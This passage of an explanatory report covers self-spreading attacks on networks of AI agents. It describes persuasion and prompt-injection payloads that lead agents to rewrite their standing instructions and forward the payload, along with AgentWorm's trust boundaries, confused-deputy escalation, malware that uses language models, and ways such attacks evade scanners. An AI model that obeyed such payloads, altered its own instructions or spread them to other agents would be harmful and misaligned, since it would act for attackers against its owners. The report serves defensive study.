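The success rate was 55% when the payload was in an agent's standing instructions and 17% when it was in an ordinary file, a difference mainly due to agents seldom trying to spread the payload from an ordinary file. An agent always sees its standing instructions, but it has to open an ordinary file and then decide that it matters. Among agents that did pass the payload on, the success rates were much closer, at about 71% and 55%.

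Some of the gap may come from differences between the agents rather than the files. The researchers did not assign the storage location, so an agent that put the payload in an ordinary file may already have been less convinced by it. The result still gives defenders a reason to watch changes to standing instructions especially closely. Zha and Wang found that models obeyed text in the user prompt more than text in the system prompt, but the files they compared all reached the model, so the two results are compatible.

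### Work, distrust and a simulated social network

An explicit warning stopped the action payloads almost completely, and giving agents coding tasks also substantially reduced the payloads' spread. Infected agents with coding tasks found their unfinished work when they woke up and forgot to mention the payload, but the tasks didn't make agents much more suspicious. Agents with empty standing instructions were more susceptible than those with the default ones. A detailed personality did not protect agents, and one told to act like a pirate accepted a payload in character.

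The second was telling agents that they had joined a network where they would periodically meet other agents. They then became more suspicious of the same kinds of request, and some pointed out that they could not verify who sent the message. This fits Banerjee and Moghaddas's finding that a claim from an unreliable source needs many more endorsements.

Papadopoulos and colleagues then built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and filled it with posts from six other agents. A payload now had to get from a post into an agent's files, remain there after the conversation was lost, and reappear in a new post that could infect the next reader. The search found posts that infected a first agent but none that infected a second, even when agents had empty standing instructions and the payload only asked them to save a harmless sentence. Agents were more distrustful, other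 posts competed for their attention, and infected agents diluted the message in their own posts. For example, one agent turned a simple welcoming ritual into a long reflection on its own existence.

The only attempt that partly succeeded combined persuasion with ordinary malware. A post encouraged agents to run an installation script, which replaced their standing instructions with an infected version, so the agents no longer had to copy anything accurately. This worked about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and 5% on GPT-5.4, and did not work on Haiku. The test covered only one hop.

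The failure on the simulated network is good evidence that these payloads do not spread easily through posts, but weaker evidence that they cannot spread at all. A post can have many readers, so even a 1% chance of infecting each one would be enough for growth if more than 100 agents read it. In the earlier chain experiment, the search tried each candidate in only three meetings per hop, so it would usually miss a 1% rate. The researchers also tested only actions on the simulated network, so the result does not show how well an ideology would spread there.

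### Is the risk limited?

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk. They argue that the payloads take a lot of resources to develop and often fail on other models, and that developers' existing work against harmful requests also reduces the risk. Attackers often have easier options too. Agents in a coding team may share one machine, so compromising a single agent can be enough, and flooding a social network with posts is simpler than getting agents to write them.

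These arguments are convincing for the systems in the study but weaker for a company where, for example, the agent with access to payments talks only to a few internal agents. An attacker might have to go through several other agents to reach it. Removing an idea could also be harder than keeping it out, because agents that are still infected can reinfect cleaned ones. In Banerjee and Moghaddas's simulated groups, agreement persisted even after the researchers removed the committed believers who had created it.

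More capable models were often more resistant, but not always. In the chains, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action payloads as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, although it had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant with the default standing instructions and less so with empty ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the payload even when its own standing instructions contained it, and warned the other agent instead. Sonnet rejected self-copying instructions whatever their content, and a search aimed specifically at Sonnet also failed. What a model treats as harmful may matter more than its general ability.

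The payloads were also fairly easy to recognise. All of them included open requests for agents to spread them, and many used the same odd vocabulary of resonance, nodes and consciousness. Most of that vocabulary seems to come from the model that wrote the payloads, since it was about as common in new payloads as in those that had survived selection. Removing it generally weakened the harmful ideologies but had little consistent effect on the actions. A defender could not rely on future payloads using this vocabulary or including such open requests.

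The models in the study are no longer among the newest, but a later experiment suggests that newer models are not automatically safe. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) used injected instructions instead of persuasion. It simulated groups of 3 to 12 people whose assistants never contacted each other and only read and wrote files for their users. From one infected file, the attacker's goal spread to the memories of 38% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The attack limited drift by getting infected assistants to send their documents to an outside server, which reinserted the original payload. This step requires internet access, which a company can restrict.

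The same work shows that a failed search for an attack is weak evidence that a model is resistant. Developing a successful attack on GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 test jobs. The researchers stopped a similar search on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, when about 20% of attacks were reaching a second hop. Luna had looked about as resistant at a comparable stage of its search.

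## Why does shared trust open the way to a worm?

Injection and persuasion both need an agent to act on something that another party supplied. Agents do this constantly, because it is how they cooperate. An agent trusts an input, in the sense used here, if it acts on the input without checking it. The argument that such trust lets worms in has four steps:

1. Agents can cooperate only by acting on what others supply.
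2. Checking everything would cost as much as doing the work alone.
3. Agent networks therefore accept some inputs unchecked.
4. A worm travels along those inputs.

The conclusion mostly holds, but step 2 overstates the cost of checking, so defenders have more options than the argument suggests.

### How much trust does cooperation need?

An agent that tests code has to run code that another agent wrote, so some trust is unavoidable, but how much a task needs is less obvious. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran 1,488 exchanges in which one agent asked for help from another that held sensitive information. When they set the second agent's trust higher, the task was more likely to succeed, but the agent also disclosed more than the task required. In their main example, an agent preparing a budget needs only a team's total payroll, but a very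 trusting agent might send it everyone's name and salary.

This result follows partly from the experiment's design, because a higher trust setting also loosened the disclosure rules and called for more detailed answers. The experiment also measures what agents disclose, while a worm depends on what they accept. The payroll example still shows that an agent can give much more trust than a task needs.

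The best case for step 2 comes from research on programs that travel between computers. *Security for Mobile Agents* (Farmer, Guttman and Swarup, 1996) points out that the sender normally can't check whether a distant computer ran a program faithfully, because a sender who already knew the right answer would not have needed to send the program. Similarly, the only sure way to check a summary of 400 documents is to read all 400.

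Many results are far easier to check than to produce. To stop a worm, a network can also check whether the action that follows a piece of work is allowed, which is often much simpler than checking whether the work is correct. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) did this in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, using a short handwritten list of permitted actions and the data each could affect. The list gave the right answer on all 60 of their test tasks, although the same group wrote both the list and the answers, and the tasks involved only 13 types of action.

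Checks that rely on a model's judgement can also block legitimate work. In the same study, a reviewing agent read reports containing a false claim that someone had already approved the task. It never approved an unsafe task, but the claim led it to reject 59% of the legitimate ones. The rejection rate was 49% in a second set of trials, and 7% once the researchers added a model call to remove such claims before the review. About one unsafe task in 24 then got past the reviewer, but a separate permission check stopped it.

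Networks accept inputs unchecked, as stated in step 3, but the burden of checking is not the only reason. Zha and Wang note that designers of personal assistants assume messages come from the owner. This is reasonable until the owner adds the assistant to a group chat, where other people can write to it. The assistant's design still treats their messages as the owner's, although nobody decided to trust them.

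A worm can also pass through inputs that somebody checks for the wrong thing, so step 4 needs a small correction. Hermes Agent scanned every skill, but rewritten versions of AgentWorm still got through.

### The five trust boundaries in AgentWorm

A trust boundary is a point where material from a less trusted source reaches something with more authority, so a careful system would check it there. Zhang and colleagues identified five such boundaries that AgentWorm exploits in OpenClaw:

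| Boundary | What the agent trusts | Who can write to it | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | All text in the model's input, whatever its source | Anyone who posts in a channel the agent reads or publishes a page it opens | Influence over what the agent does in that session |
| Standing instructions | Files that load at the start of every session | The owner and the agent itself | Lasting control over the agent's behaviour |
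| Skills | Setup steps and other directions in a skill | The skill's publisher | A way to change the standing instructions |
| Tools | The model's decision to use a tool | Nobody directly, but anyone whose text influences the model | Use of the agent's commands, files and accounts |
| Supply chain | Packages from the public marketplace | Any user who publishes there | Code that runs with all of the agent's permissions |

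OpenClaw's files are meant to have different levels of authority, with standing instructions at the top, skills in the middle and memory files at the bottom. The program doesn't enforce this order, so a skill can tell the agent to edit its standing instructions. If the agent complies, it will treat the skill publisher's instructions as its owner's from then on. This may partly explain why skills were AgentWorm's most successful route.

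The same package can involve both the skill boundary, which concerns the text the model reads, and the supply-chain boundary, which concerns the code the machine runs. A scanner that looks for malicious code could therefore approve a package that contains harmful instructions in ordinary English. OpenClaw's marketplace scans packages automatically but does not require human review, and the agent does not check a publisher's signature or confine a new package to a sandbox.

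An attack usually crosses several boundaries, so protecting only one is rarely enough. For example, protecting the standing instructions would prevent an infection from lasting in those files, but a malicious message could still cause the agent to misuse its tools during the session.

Hermes Agent has the same five boundaries, but it is more exposed in one respect. All sessions on a machine share a single file that describes the agent's personality, so anyone who gets text into that file affects every session.

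### The confused deputy

In security engineering, a confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for somebody else's purpose. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named the problem after an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns programmers' code into a form the computer can run. The compiler recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the billing records. One user asked the compiler to save debugging output and gave it the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the request and the company lost its billing information.

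Hardy went through the checks that the compiler might have made and found a problem with each:

- Refusing to write to other directories would have removed a useful feature.
- Refusing to write to its own directory would have blocked users with a legitimate reason to save files there.
- Protecting the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed.

The problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and could not specify which one it was using. Hardy's solution was a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. Users would give the compiler a token for their output file. Someone without access to the billing records would have no token for them, so knowing the file's name would not help.

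An agent that holds its owner's passwords and reads strangers' text is in much the same position as Tymshare's compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences. An agent's decisions depend on wording and chance, its authority may come through a long series of people, companies and programs, and the attacker's request is buried in a document or email instead of given as an explicit command. Chance makes an agent harder to test than the compiler, which would have made the same mistake every time.

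*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) demonstrated the problem in a household system. An untrusted search agent asked the other agents to help unlock the front door, and the agent that controlled the lock opened it. Text planted in a search result could make even a benign search agent send the same request.

### How trust travels along a chain

Trust is transitive when an agent that acts on a colleague's requests ends up acting on the requests of whoever influences that colleague. Suppose a software company has three agents:

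- The web reader opens public pages and sends summaries to the planner. It can't edit files or run commands.
- The planner turns those summaries into tasks. It can't change the company's product itself.
- The deployer can change the product and publish new versions to customers. It accepts tasks only from the planner.

An outsider writes a package and claims in a forum post that a security fix requires it. The web reader includes the claim in its summary, and the planner creates a task to add the package. The deployer confirms that the task came from the planner, adds the package and publishes the new version. The outsider, who has no account at the company, has changed what its customers run. All three agents stayed within their permissions, and the deployer's check worked as the company intended.

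The outsider therefore had, in effect, the deployer's authority. The company had restricted what the web reader could do itself, but not what other agents would do because of its summaries. If customers' agents install the new version and pass the package on, the attack becomes a worm. In 2025, a real worm spread in a broadly similar way through npm, a public library of JavaScript packages.

A longer chain makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not reduce the damage if it does. Suppose the web reader repeats the claim 40% of the time, the planner acts on it 25% of the time, and the deployer completes the task 50% of the time. Then 5% of posts succeed (0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5). An outsider who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, and each success would carry the deployer's full authority.

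Safin and colleagues tested a similar chain, in which a supervisor passed tasks to a researcher, then a validator, then an executor that could change a database of email records. When they replaced the validator with a program that forged approvals, the executor carried out every unsafe action. Requiring a signature on each approval did not help if the attacker had the signing key. Checking each action against an independent policy blocked all the unsafe actions, even though the forged approvals continued. A signature shows who sent a request but not whether it is permissible. In the software company, a signature would have confirmed that the planner sent the task.

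The same experiment shows that the last agent's authority is only an upper limit on what an outsider can gain. When the researchers planted a false approval in a retrieved document instead of replacing the validator, no unsafe action went through, even without the signature and policy checks. They tested only one model and one style of false approval, so a better-disguised claim might succeed.

A network can limit transitive trust by keeping track of where authority came from. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes that agents should be able to trace the authority for every step back to permission that a person gave. The deployer could then check whether anyone had authorised new packages on the basis of a forum post. *Things that Go Bump in the Net*, a 1990s page from IBM Research, gives a blunter rule, that an agent should be trusted only as far as the least trusted party that could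 have altered its program or internal state. By that rule, the planner deserves no more trust than a stranger on a forum whenever it works from the web reader's summaries. The rule is safe, but it would prevent the planner from doing much of its job. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) includes this rule as the strictest setting of an adjustable formula for combining trust scores.

### Peer-to-peer networks

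In a peer-to-peer network, users' computers exchange files directly, and each keeps a list of neighbours. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2005), in *A First Look at Peer-to-Peer Worms*, warned that a worm could use those lists to find its next victims. The best-known worms of the time tried random internet addresses, many of which were unused, and the failed connections helped defenders detect the worms. A worm that followed neighbour lists would spread faster, cause few failed connections and produce traffic that looked like the network's normal traffic.

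A worm can use an agent's contacts and channels in the same way. The peer-to-peer worm used the list to find computers but still needed a software flaw to get into each one. When agents act on messages from their contacts, however, a worm can use the contact list both to find other agents and to get into them.

### Mobile agents

In the 1990s, "agent" often meant a program that moved from one computer to another. *Itinerant Agents for Mobile Computing* (Chess, Grosof and colleagues, 1995) described programs that would roam among servers, interacting at meeting points, until they had finished a job for their user. Server operators had to trust visiting programs not to damage their machines, and users had to trust the servers to run their programs properly.

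Mobile-agent systems broke long-standing security assumptions. *Security Issues in Mobile Code Systems* (Chess, 1998) lists several, including that programs come from known sources, stay on one machine and do what the person running them intends. The standard advice was not to run programs that arrived over a network, but these systems existed to run them. Advising today's agents not to read text from strangers would likewise rule out work they are meant to do.

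Hosts had some protection from visiting programs. Jansen and Karygiannis noted in *Mobile Agent Security* that a host had to accept code that nobody there had reviewed, but it could restrict what the code did. The visiting programs had less protection. Wilhelm, Staamann and Buttyán (1998) observed in *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems* that the programming language Java could limit visiting code but had no way to protect that code from its host.

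Farmer and colleagues illustrated the danger with a program that compares fares on two competing airlines' servers. The second airline could raise the first one's fare in the program's memory, or the first airline could change the order from two seats to 100 so that its rival's flight would appear full. A signature can protect the program's code but not the data it collects, because that data has to change. They recommended sealing everything that stays constant and making important decisions on a neutral computer.

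In another of their examples, an untrusted computer swapped two addresses in the memory of a program sent to collect security data from it. The program's code was still genuine, but when it returned, it spied on its own base. AgentWorm similarly leaves OpenClaw's code and the model's weights unchanged but alters the files they rely on.

IBM Research thought that viruses could not spread between agents as long as the system stopped one agent from altering another's code. It reported a consensus that there was no particular reason to allow such changes. That protection is much weaker for agents built on language models, because an infected agent doesn't need access to another agent's files if it can get that agent to edit them.

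### When trust helps defenders

The links that carry a worm can also carry warnings, patches and revocations of permissions or keys. Zhou and colleagues modelled this with "guardian" computers that could detect the worm and were immune to it. A guardian that detected the worm sent an alert to its neighbours, and each healthy computer that received the alert became immune and passed the alert on.

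If the worm and the alert travel at the same speed, a computer becomes infected only when no guardian is on the shortest path to it from the worm's starting point. If a share p of computers are guardians, the chance that a computer i hops away has no guardian on that path is (1 − p)^i. With 5% guardians, the worm infects about 77% of computers five hops away and 36% of those 20 hops away. Well-connected networks have short paths, so a few guardians placed at random leave many computers exposed.

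In simulations of up to 40,000 computers, guardians worked better when the researchers placed more of them at the best-connected points. Software variety also helped, because computers without the flaw blocked the worm but still relayed alerts. Worms did better when they started with a long list of addresses, and giving the guardians their own private network then made only a limited difference.

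Trust favours the defenders only if recipients can tell a real alert from a false one. If computers respond to alerts by shutting down, an attacker can disable the network by sending false alerts. Zhou and colleagues suggested that alerts either include evidence any computer can test with little computation or be signed by a central authority.

Testable evidence is harder to produce for a text worm, because the same payload may work on a model in one trial and fail in the next. The evidence would also contain the payload, so an agent that read it might become infected. Ordinary software can receive the alert and act on it more safely. A marketplace can withdraw a malicious skill, and a company can cancel the deployer's key, without any agent having to accept a message.

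Revocations also have to reach work already in progress. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that checking permissions only at the start of a long task is not enough, and that agents may keep running after somebody shuts down their supervisor. At the software company, cancelling the planner's authority would not by itself stop a task the deployer had already accepted.

Even a genuine warning that arrives in time helps only if the recipients act on it, and not all recipients acted on the health service's alerts before WannaCry.

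## What does polymorphism do to detection?

To block a worm, a defender normally needs a description of it. If every copy is identical, a description taken from one captured copy fits all the others. The copies of a polymorphic worm differ, so a filter that recognises one may miss the next. They still have to do the same things, so the defender can look for that behaviour instead, but this is slower than matching text or code and more likely to flag something harmless.

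### How signature scanning works

Early antivirus programs searched files for fixed strings of bytes. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes how an analyst took apart a captured virus to find a sequence of instructions that was unique to it and present in every copy. The scanner then searched for that sequence, called a signature. By November 1996, virus writers had produced more than 10,000 viruses for the DOS operating system, and searching whole files for so many signatures was slow. Most viruses attached themselves to the beginning or end of a program, so a scanner could catch the vast majority by reading less than eight kilobytes of each program.

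A detector produces a false positive when it flags a harmless file and a false negative when it misses a malicious one. Short signatures cause more false positives, because a harmless program may contain the same few bytes by chance. This became a problem when virus writers began to encrypt their code, because the unscrambling routine might contain just 10 or 15 distinctive bytes. Scanners therefore tried to undo the encryption, which was usually simple, and check the code inside.

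### Grades of variation

Virus writers then began to vary the routine as well. Antivirus researchers distinguish several grades of variation:

| Grade | What changes from copy to copy | What a scanner can still look for |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted | The scrambled body | The unscrambling routine |
| Oligomorphic | The body, and a routine built from a limited stock of parts | Each possible routine or part |
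| Polymorphic | The body, and a routine that the virus generates afresh | The body, once it has unscrambled itself |
| Metamorphic | The whole program | Behaviour, or any traces the rewriting leaves |

Memorial, an oligomorphic virus for Windows 95, could produce 96 versions of its unscrambling routine, few enough for a scanner to list them all. Mark Washburn wrote the first known polymorphic virus, 1260, in 1990 by adding encryption and a randomised unscrambling routine to the published code of an earlier virus, Vienna. According to Nachenberg, some later viruses could generate billions of billions of billions of different routines, too many to list.

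Polymorphic viruses carried a component that built each new routine from instructions with the same overall effect. Random changes would usually have crashed the program, which would have stopped the virus and alerted the user.

Antivirus companies responded by letting the virus unscramble itself. The scanner ran a suspicious program inside a simulated computer, where it could do no damage, and searched the simulated memory for signatures as it ran. This worked because a polymorphic virus has to unscramble its body before it can spread, and the body is the same in every copy. Deciding when to stop the simulation was hard. Running each program for five minutes would catch almost everything but take far too long, while stopping after 15 instructions would miss some viruses.

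A metamorphic virus has no fixed body to reveal. Strictly speaking, a text payload that agents reword is also metamorphic, because it has no original hidden inside it, although most people would call it polymorphic.

Defenders of agent networks could still borrow the idea of the simulated computer. They could give a suspicious skill to a disposable agent in a sandbox, an enclosed environment whose contents cannot change the machine outside it, and watch what the agent does. Because agents behave partly by chance, defenders would need to repeat the test. If a payload works on the test agent 40% of the time, a single trial would miss it 60% of the time, and in a set of five independent trials, all five would miss it about 8% of the time.

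### Why no detector is perfect

Fred Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can examine every other program and decide without error whether it is a virus. (He is not the Cohen of the Morris II study.) The proof assumes that a perfect detector exists and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose a detector, D, gives the right answer for every program.
2. Somebody writes a program that runs D on itself. If D's answer is "virus", the program does nothing. If the answer is "not a virus", the program infects other programs.
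3. If D answers "virus", the program infects nothing. It is therefore not a virus, and D is wrong.
4. If D answers "not a virus", the program spreads. It is therefore a virus, and D is wrong again.

D therefore cannot exist. Cohen used a similar argument for viruses that change. Suppose a program could always tell whether two pieces of code do the same thing. Two versions of a virus could use it to compare themselves, then behave differently if the answer is yes and identically if it is no. Either way the answer is wrong, so no such program can exist. Both results extend to agents that can run commands, because such an agent could run the contradictory program in either argument.

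Real scanners have a narrower task, since they mostly look for known viruses on a known type of computer. Even this can be very hard. Diomidis Spinellis proved in 2003 that reliably identifying a changing virus of limited length is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

His proof uses a virus that carries a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. Each new copy tests one combination of values and records whether any combination so far has made the formula true. To decide whether a copy with a positive record could descend from the original, a detector has to determine whether any combination makes the formula true. With six variables there are only 64 combinations, but with 100 there are about 10^30.

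Another approach is to model polymorphic code as a class instead of identifying one virus at a time. *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (Song, Locasto and colleagues, 2007) tested this approach on shellcode, the short pieces of code that attackers inject through software flaws. The researchers took 10,000 samples from each of six tools that generate polymorphic shellcode and measured how much the unscrambling routines varied. On a scale where random bytes score 1, the tools scored between 0.07 and 0.91. Some tools left a fixed trace in every sample, which a scanner could use, but the traces differed from tool to tool. The researchers concluded that polymorphic code is too varied to model and that modelling normal content is more promising.

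### What the proofs leave open

*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) points out that the impossibility proof rules out a detector that is right about every program, but not one that is right nearly all the time. Designers can also choose which errors to accept. Flagging every program eliminates false negatives, flagging none eliminates false positives, and commercial products fall somewhere in between.

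Spinellis noted that a detector for the virus in his proof could ignore the record of the puzzle and flag anything with the virus's copying function. It would catch every version quickly. It would also flag some programs that could never have descended from the original, but few users would mind. Cohen likewise noted that for any particular virus, some scheme can detect it, though no scheme can detect every virus.

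A defender may be able to contain a virus without identifying it. Evans describes a system that makes a suspicious program change temporary copies of files instead of the originals, then discards the copies. This prevents a lasting infection, but it also discards any useful changes the program makes.

Modelling normal content, as Song and colleagues recommend, would suit some agent networks better than others. If a billing agent only sends an invoice number and an amount, a paragraph about editing files stands out. Unusual messages are harder to spot when agents discuss their work in ordinary prose, because almost anything could be normal.

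### One scanner for everyone

Shared stores and skill marketplaces make each detection error matter more. Suppose 1,000 companies run their own scanners, each of which independently misses 2% of a worm's variants. A new variant gets past about 20 of them. If all the companies instead rely on one marketplace scanner that also misses 2%, it blocks about 49 of every 50 new variants, but any variant it misses becomes available to all 1,000 companies.

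The average exposure is the same, but the attacker's job is easier. An attacker who submits 100 variants to the marketplace has about an 87% chance of getting at least one through, provided the scanner's errors are independent. To get similar odds against the separate scanners, the attacker would have to send 100 variants to each of 1,000 companies, which would give many more people a chance to notice. Cohen wrote in 1984 that if everyone used the same defence, there could be an ultimate virus, so it made sense for users to have a variety of defences.

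Zhang and colleagues report that Hermes Agent's scanner never flagged AgentWorm's instruction to spread, which was in plain English. A malicious package that passes a scan also benefits from the trust that people and agents place in the marketplace.

A central marketplace makes mistakes easier to correct because its operator can withdraw a malicious package for everyone at once. But someone must first recognise the package as malicious, and withdrawing one version does not remove a reworded version under another name.

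### The price of rewording

Text is easier to vary than code because a paragraph with one wrong word usually still makes sense, while one wrong instruction can crash a program. But each agent rewords the previous agent's version instead of the original, so errors can build up, as they did with the persuasive ideas that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied.

Zhang and colleagues measured this cost by running 30 chains of up to five hops for each of AgentWorm's routes:

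| Route | How the payload travels | Average hops completed | Success rate per hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | A fixed file | 4.8 | 96% |
| Web page | A fixed page | 4.1 | 86% |
| Direct message | Text that each agent writes out again | 3.0 | 74% |

As agents rewrote the direct messages, an order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a peer, and the directions for changing the standing instructions became vaguer. This rewording probably explains most of the gap between messages and skills, because direct messages fell behind only when the payload had to pass through several agents. In the single-infection trials, they had worked slightly better than skills on MiniMax-M2.5, the experiment's default model.

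The per-hop rates are only a rough guide, because a constant rate of 74% would give an average chain of about 2.2 hops instead of 3.0. The other two routes show a similar mismatch.

AgentWorm also included a step meant to limit variation between copies. After sending the payload, the infected agent asked the newly infected agent to show its updated file, compared it with the intended text word by word, and sent corrections. An accurate copy is more likely to work than a loose one, but it is also easier to recognise.

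It is also unclear how well the reworded copies would have avoided a scanner. In the main trials, the researchers checked for infection by searching each agent's standing instructions for keywords from the payload, so every copy they counted contained text that a scanner could also have searched for. They would have counted a working copy as a failure if it contained none of the keywords.

An attacker can avoid drift by keeping the original in one place for each new host to fetch. AgentWorm's web route kept it on a web page, and the attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* kept it on an outside server. But the address then has to stay the same, or at least keep leading to the original, which gives defenders something to block.

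### A worked example

Suppose each infected agent meets five others and infects 63% of them, which was AgentWorm's overall success rate. Then R = 5 × 0.63 = 3.15, and the infection grows quickly. Now suppose the network's owners capture a copy of the worm and add it to a blocklist.

- If all copies are identical and the blocklist stops 95% of them, R falls to 3.15 × 0.05, or about 0.16. A hundred infected agents would infect about 16 more, those would infect two or three, and the outbreak would end.
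- If every copy is different, none matches the blocklist. The relay tests suggest that reworded copies work about 77% as well as fixed ones (0.74 ÷ 0.96). R is then 3.15 × 0.77, or about 2.4, and the infection keeps growing.

Rewording reduces this worm's new infections by 23%. The worm still spreads more by rewording whenever the blocklist would have stopped more than 23% of identical copies, which any reasonable blocklist would.

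The example is a worst case for the defender, because real reworded copies often share phrases and some would match the blocklist. It also assumes that the copies get no weaker after the first rewording. Even in this case, any replacement for the blocklist that stops about 60% of the varied copies would bring R below 1.

### Detecting the act of copying

A worm has to copy itself, however much its copies vary, so a defender can look for signs of copying. Singh, Estan and colleagues looked for these signs in network traffic in *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (2004). One of their main reasons was that experts could take hours or days to write a signature by hand, whereas the Slammer worm had infected its vulnerable population in under 10 minutes.

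The Earlybird system counted how often each string of bytes appeared on the network and how many different machines sent and received it. A string that was both very common and widely dispersed probably belonged to a worm, so Earlybird automatically turned it into a signature. The researchers ran it for eight months on part of the network at the University of California, San Diego. It produced signatures for every worm known to be active there and also caught Blaster, MyDoom and Kibuv.B before anyone had publicly disclosed them. The relatively few false positives came mostly from spam and a common networking protocol, and the researchers could add these to a list of exceptions.

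Earlybird depends on some part of the worm staying the same. An infected skill would stay the same as it spread, but so would a popular harmless one, and newsletters and standard forms also go from many senders to many recipients. In an agent network, wide circulation alone would justify inspecting something, but not blocking it.

*Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) addressed worms whose copies have much less in common. A conventional worm gets in through a software flaw, and to exploit that flaw every copy must send certain fragments, such as a command word or part of a memory address. Each fragment alone is too common to be a signature. For example, the researchers found address fragments from real worms in harmless web traffic. But harmless traffic seldom contains all of a worm's fragments together, so Polygraph searched for the whole set.

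To make the test hard, the researchers filled the changeable code in their worms with random bytes, leaving only the fragments needed to exploit the flaw. They report low rates of false positives and false negatives. Nearly all of the more than 15 flaws they surveyed required fixed fragments to exploit, though they did not claim that this is true of every flaw.

A text worm doesn't have to exploit a flaw of that kind, so it doesn't need any particular words. It still has to get an agent to keep the payload and pass it on. A detector modelled on Polygraph could therefore look for a combination of requests in a message from another agent, such as asking the recipient both to change its standing instructions and to share the text with others. Either request might be innocent on its own, but together they are suspicious. Recognising them in any wording would probably take a language model, which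 could make mistakes or follow the payload's instructions.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, who created Morris II, also proposed a detector based on replication. By their definition, the payload appears in both the model's input and its output, so a defender can look for text that passes from one to the other. This has an advantage over a filter that checks one conversation at a time. If a payload arrives on Monday and the agent retrieves it on Thursday, it is in the model's input again, and the detector can compare it with Thursday's reply. A payload in the standing instructions is also part of the input, and an agent seldom has a good reason to send those instructions to anyone.

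Agents also often copy text harmlessly, as when they quote the messages they answer, forward memos or reuse templates. Cohen noticed the same problem with programs. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus by his definition. Heavy rewording would also make the input and output less alike, and an agent that spreads a worm by recommending a skill may send only the skill's name.

When worms are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose a company's agents send 10,000 messages a day, and 10 of them carry a worm. A detector that catches 90% of the infected messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 109 alarms a day, of which only nine would be real. Holding the flagged messages for a second check might be practical, but deleting them all would disrupt the company's work.

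### Malware that uses a language model to rewrite itself

Some malware developers have tried to use a language model to rewrite their code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, malware the group found in early June. It requests new versions of its own code from Google's Gemini model, apparently to avoid signature scanners. One variant was meant to replace all of its code every hour. PROMPTFLUX also tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders.

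PROMPTFLUX was unfinished. Its author had disabled the function that would have updated the code, although the program did record the model's replies. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that the program could not yet compromise a victim's machine. It is therefore good evidence that somebody wanted this kind of malware, but not that the method works against scanners.

Each new version of PROMPTFLUX had to include the same Gemini access key, the same decoy program and the logic for the next rewrite. A scanner may be able to find the key or the decoy, a company can watch for unexpected connections to a model provider, and the provider can cancel the key. Google says it disabled the accounts and other resources connected with the malware.

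A Russian government-backed group, APT28, had already used a second program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls this its first observation of malware querying a language model in live operations. PROMPTSTEAL has a model generate commands to collect documents and information about the computer, then runs them. The report does not describe it as rewriting itself. Because the commands are not stored in the program, a scanner can't find them there, but it can look for the fixed requests that the program sends to the model.

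Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a follow-up published in February 2026, reports that attackers used AI in the last three months of 2025 to work more productively on reconnaissance, deception and malware development. These gains don't require the malware to contact a model after its release. PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL relied on models hosted by other companies, which could cut off their access. A provider couldn't do this to a worm that ran a model on the machines it infected.

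## Can a worm reason about each machine and live on stolen computing power?

Researchers have built worms that can do each of these things on laboratory networks of deliberately vulnerable machines. Like the Morris worm, such a worm breaks into machines, so it doesn't need to find an agent that will obey it. It uses a language model to work out how to get into each one. The model can run on hardware the worm has already taken over, so no AI company can cut off the worm's access to it. The evidence that worms can plan these attacks is stronger than the evidence that they can run on stolen hardware, because the largest experiment tested the two separately.

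### Fixed attacks and generated attacks

A conventional worm exploits a fixed set of flaws that its author chose in advance. A machine with none of those flaws is safe from it, whatever other weaknesses the machine has. This is why a single Windows update was enough to keep WannaCry out.

An adaptive worm's model looks at what a machine is running, proposes a weakness and tries an attack, rather than working from a fixed list. If the attack fails, the model uses the result to choose another. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls the older, fixed-list approach "encoded logic" and the newer one "generated logic".

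Suppose every machine in a company has the same three weaknesses, and an attack on any one of them independently works 40% of the time. A conventional worm that can exploit only the first weakness gets into 40% of the machines it tries, and none once the company patches that flaw. An adaptive worm that can try all three gets into 78% of machines before the patch (1 − 0.6³) and 64% afterwards (1 − 0.6²). To keep it out completely, the company has to find and fix the other two weaknesses as well.

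Software vendors can't patch some weaknesses, such as a default password that nobody changed or a folder that an administrator opened to the wrong people. These mistakes differ from one machine to the next, so they are hard to exploit with a fixed program. A model that can examine each machine is better suited to exploiting them.

### The 33-host experiment

In a study published in June 2026, Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, released an adaptive worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The machines stood in for a company's Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices, and each had at least one planted weakness. The worm started on one machine with no information about the others and ran for seven days without human involvement. The researchers repeated the experiment 15 times.

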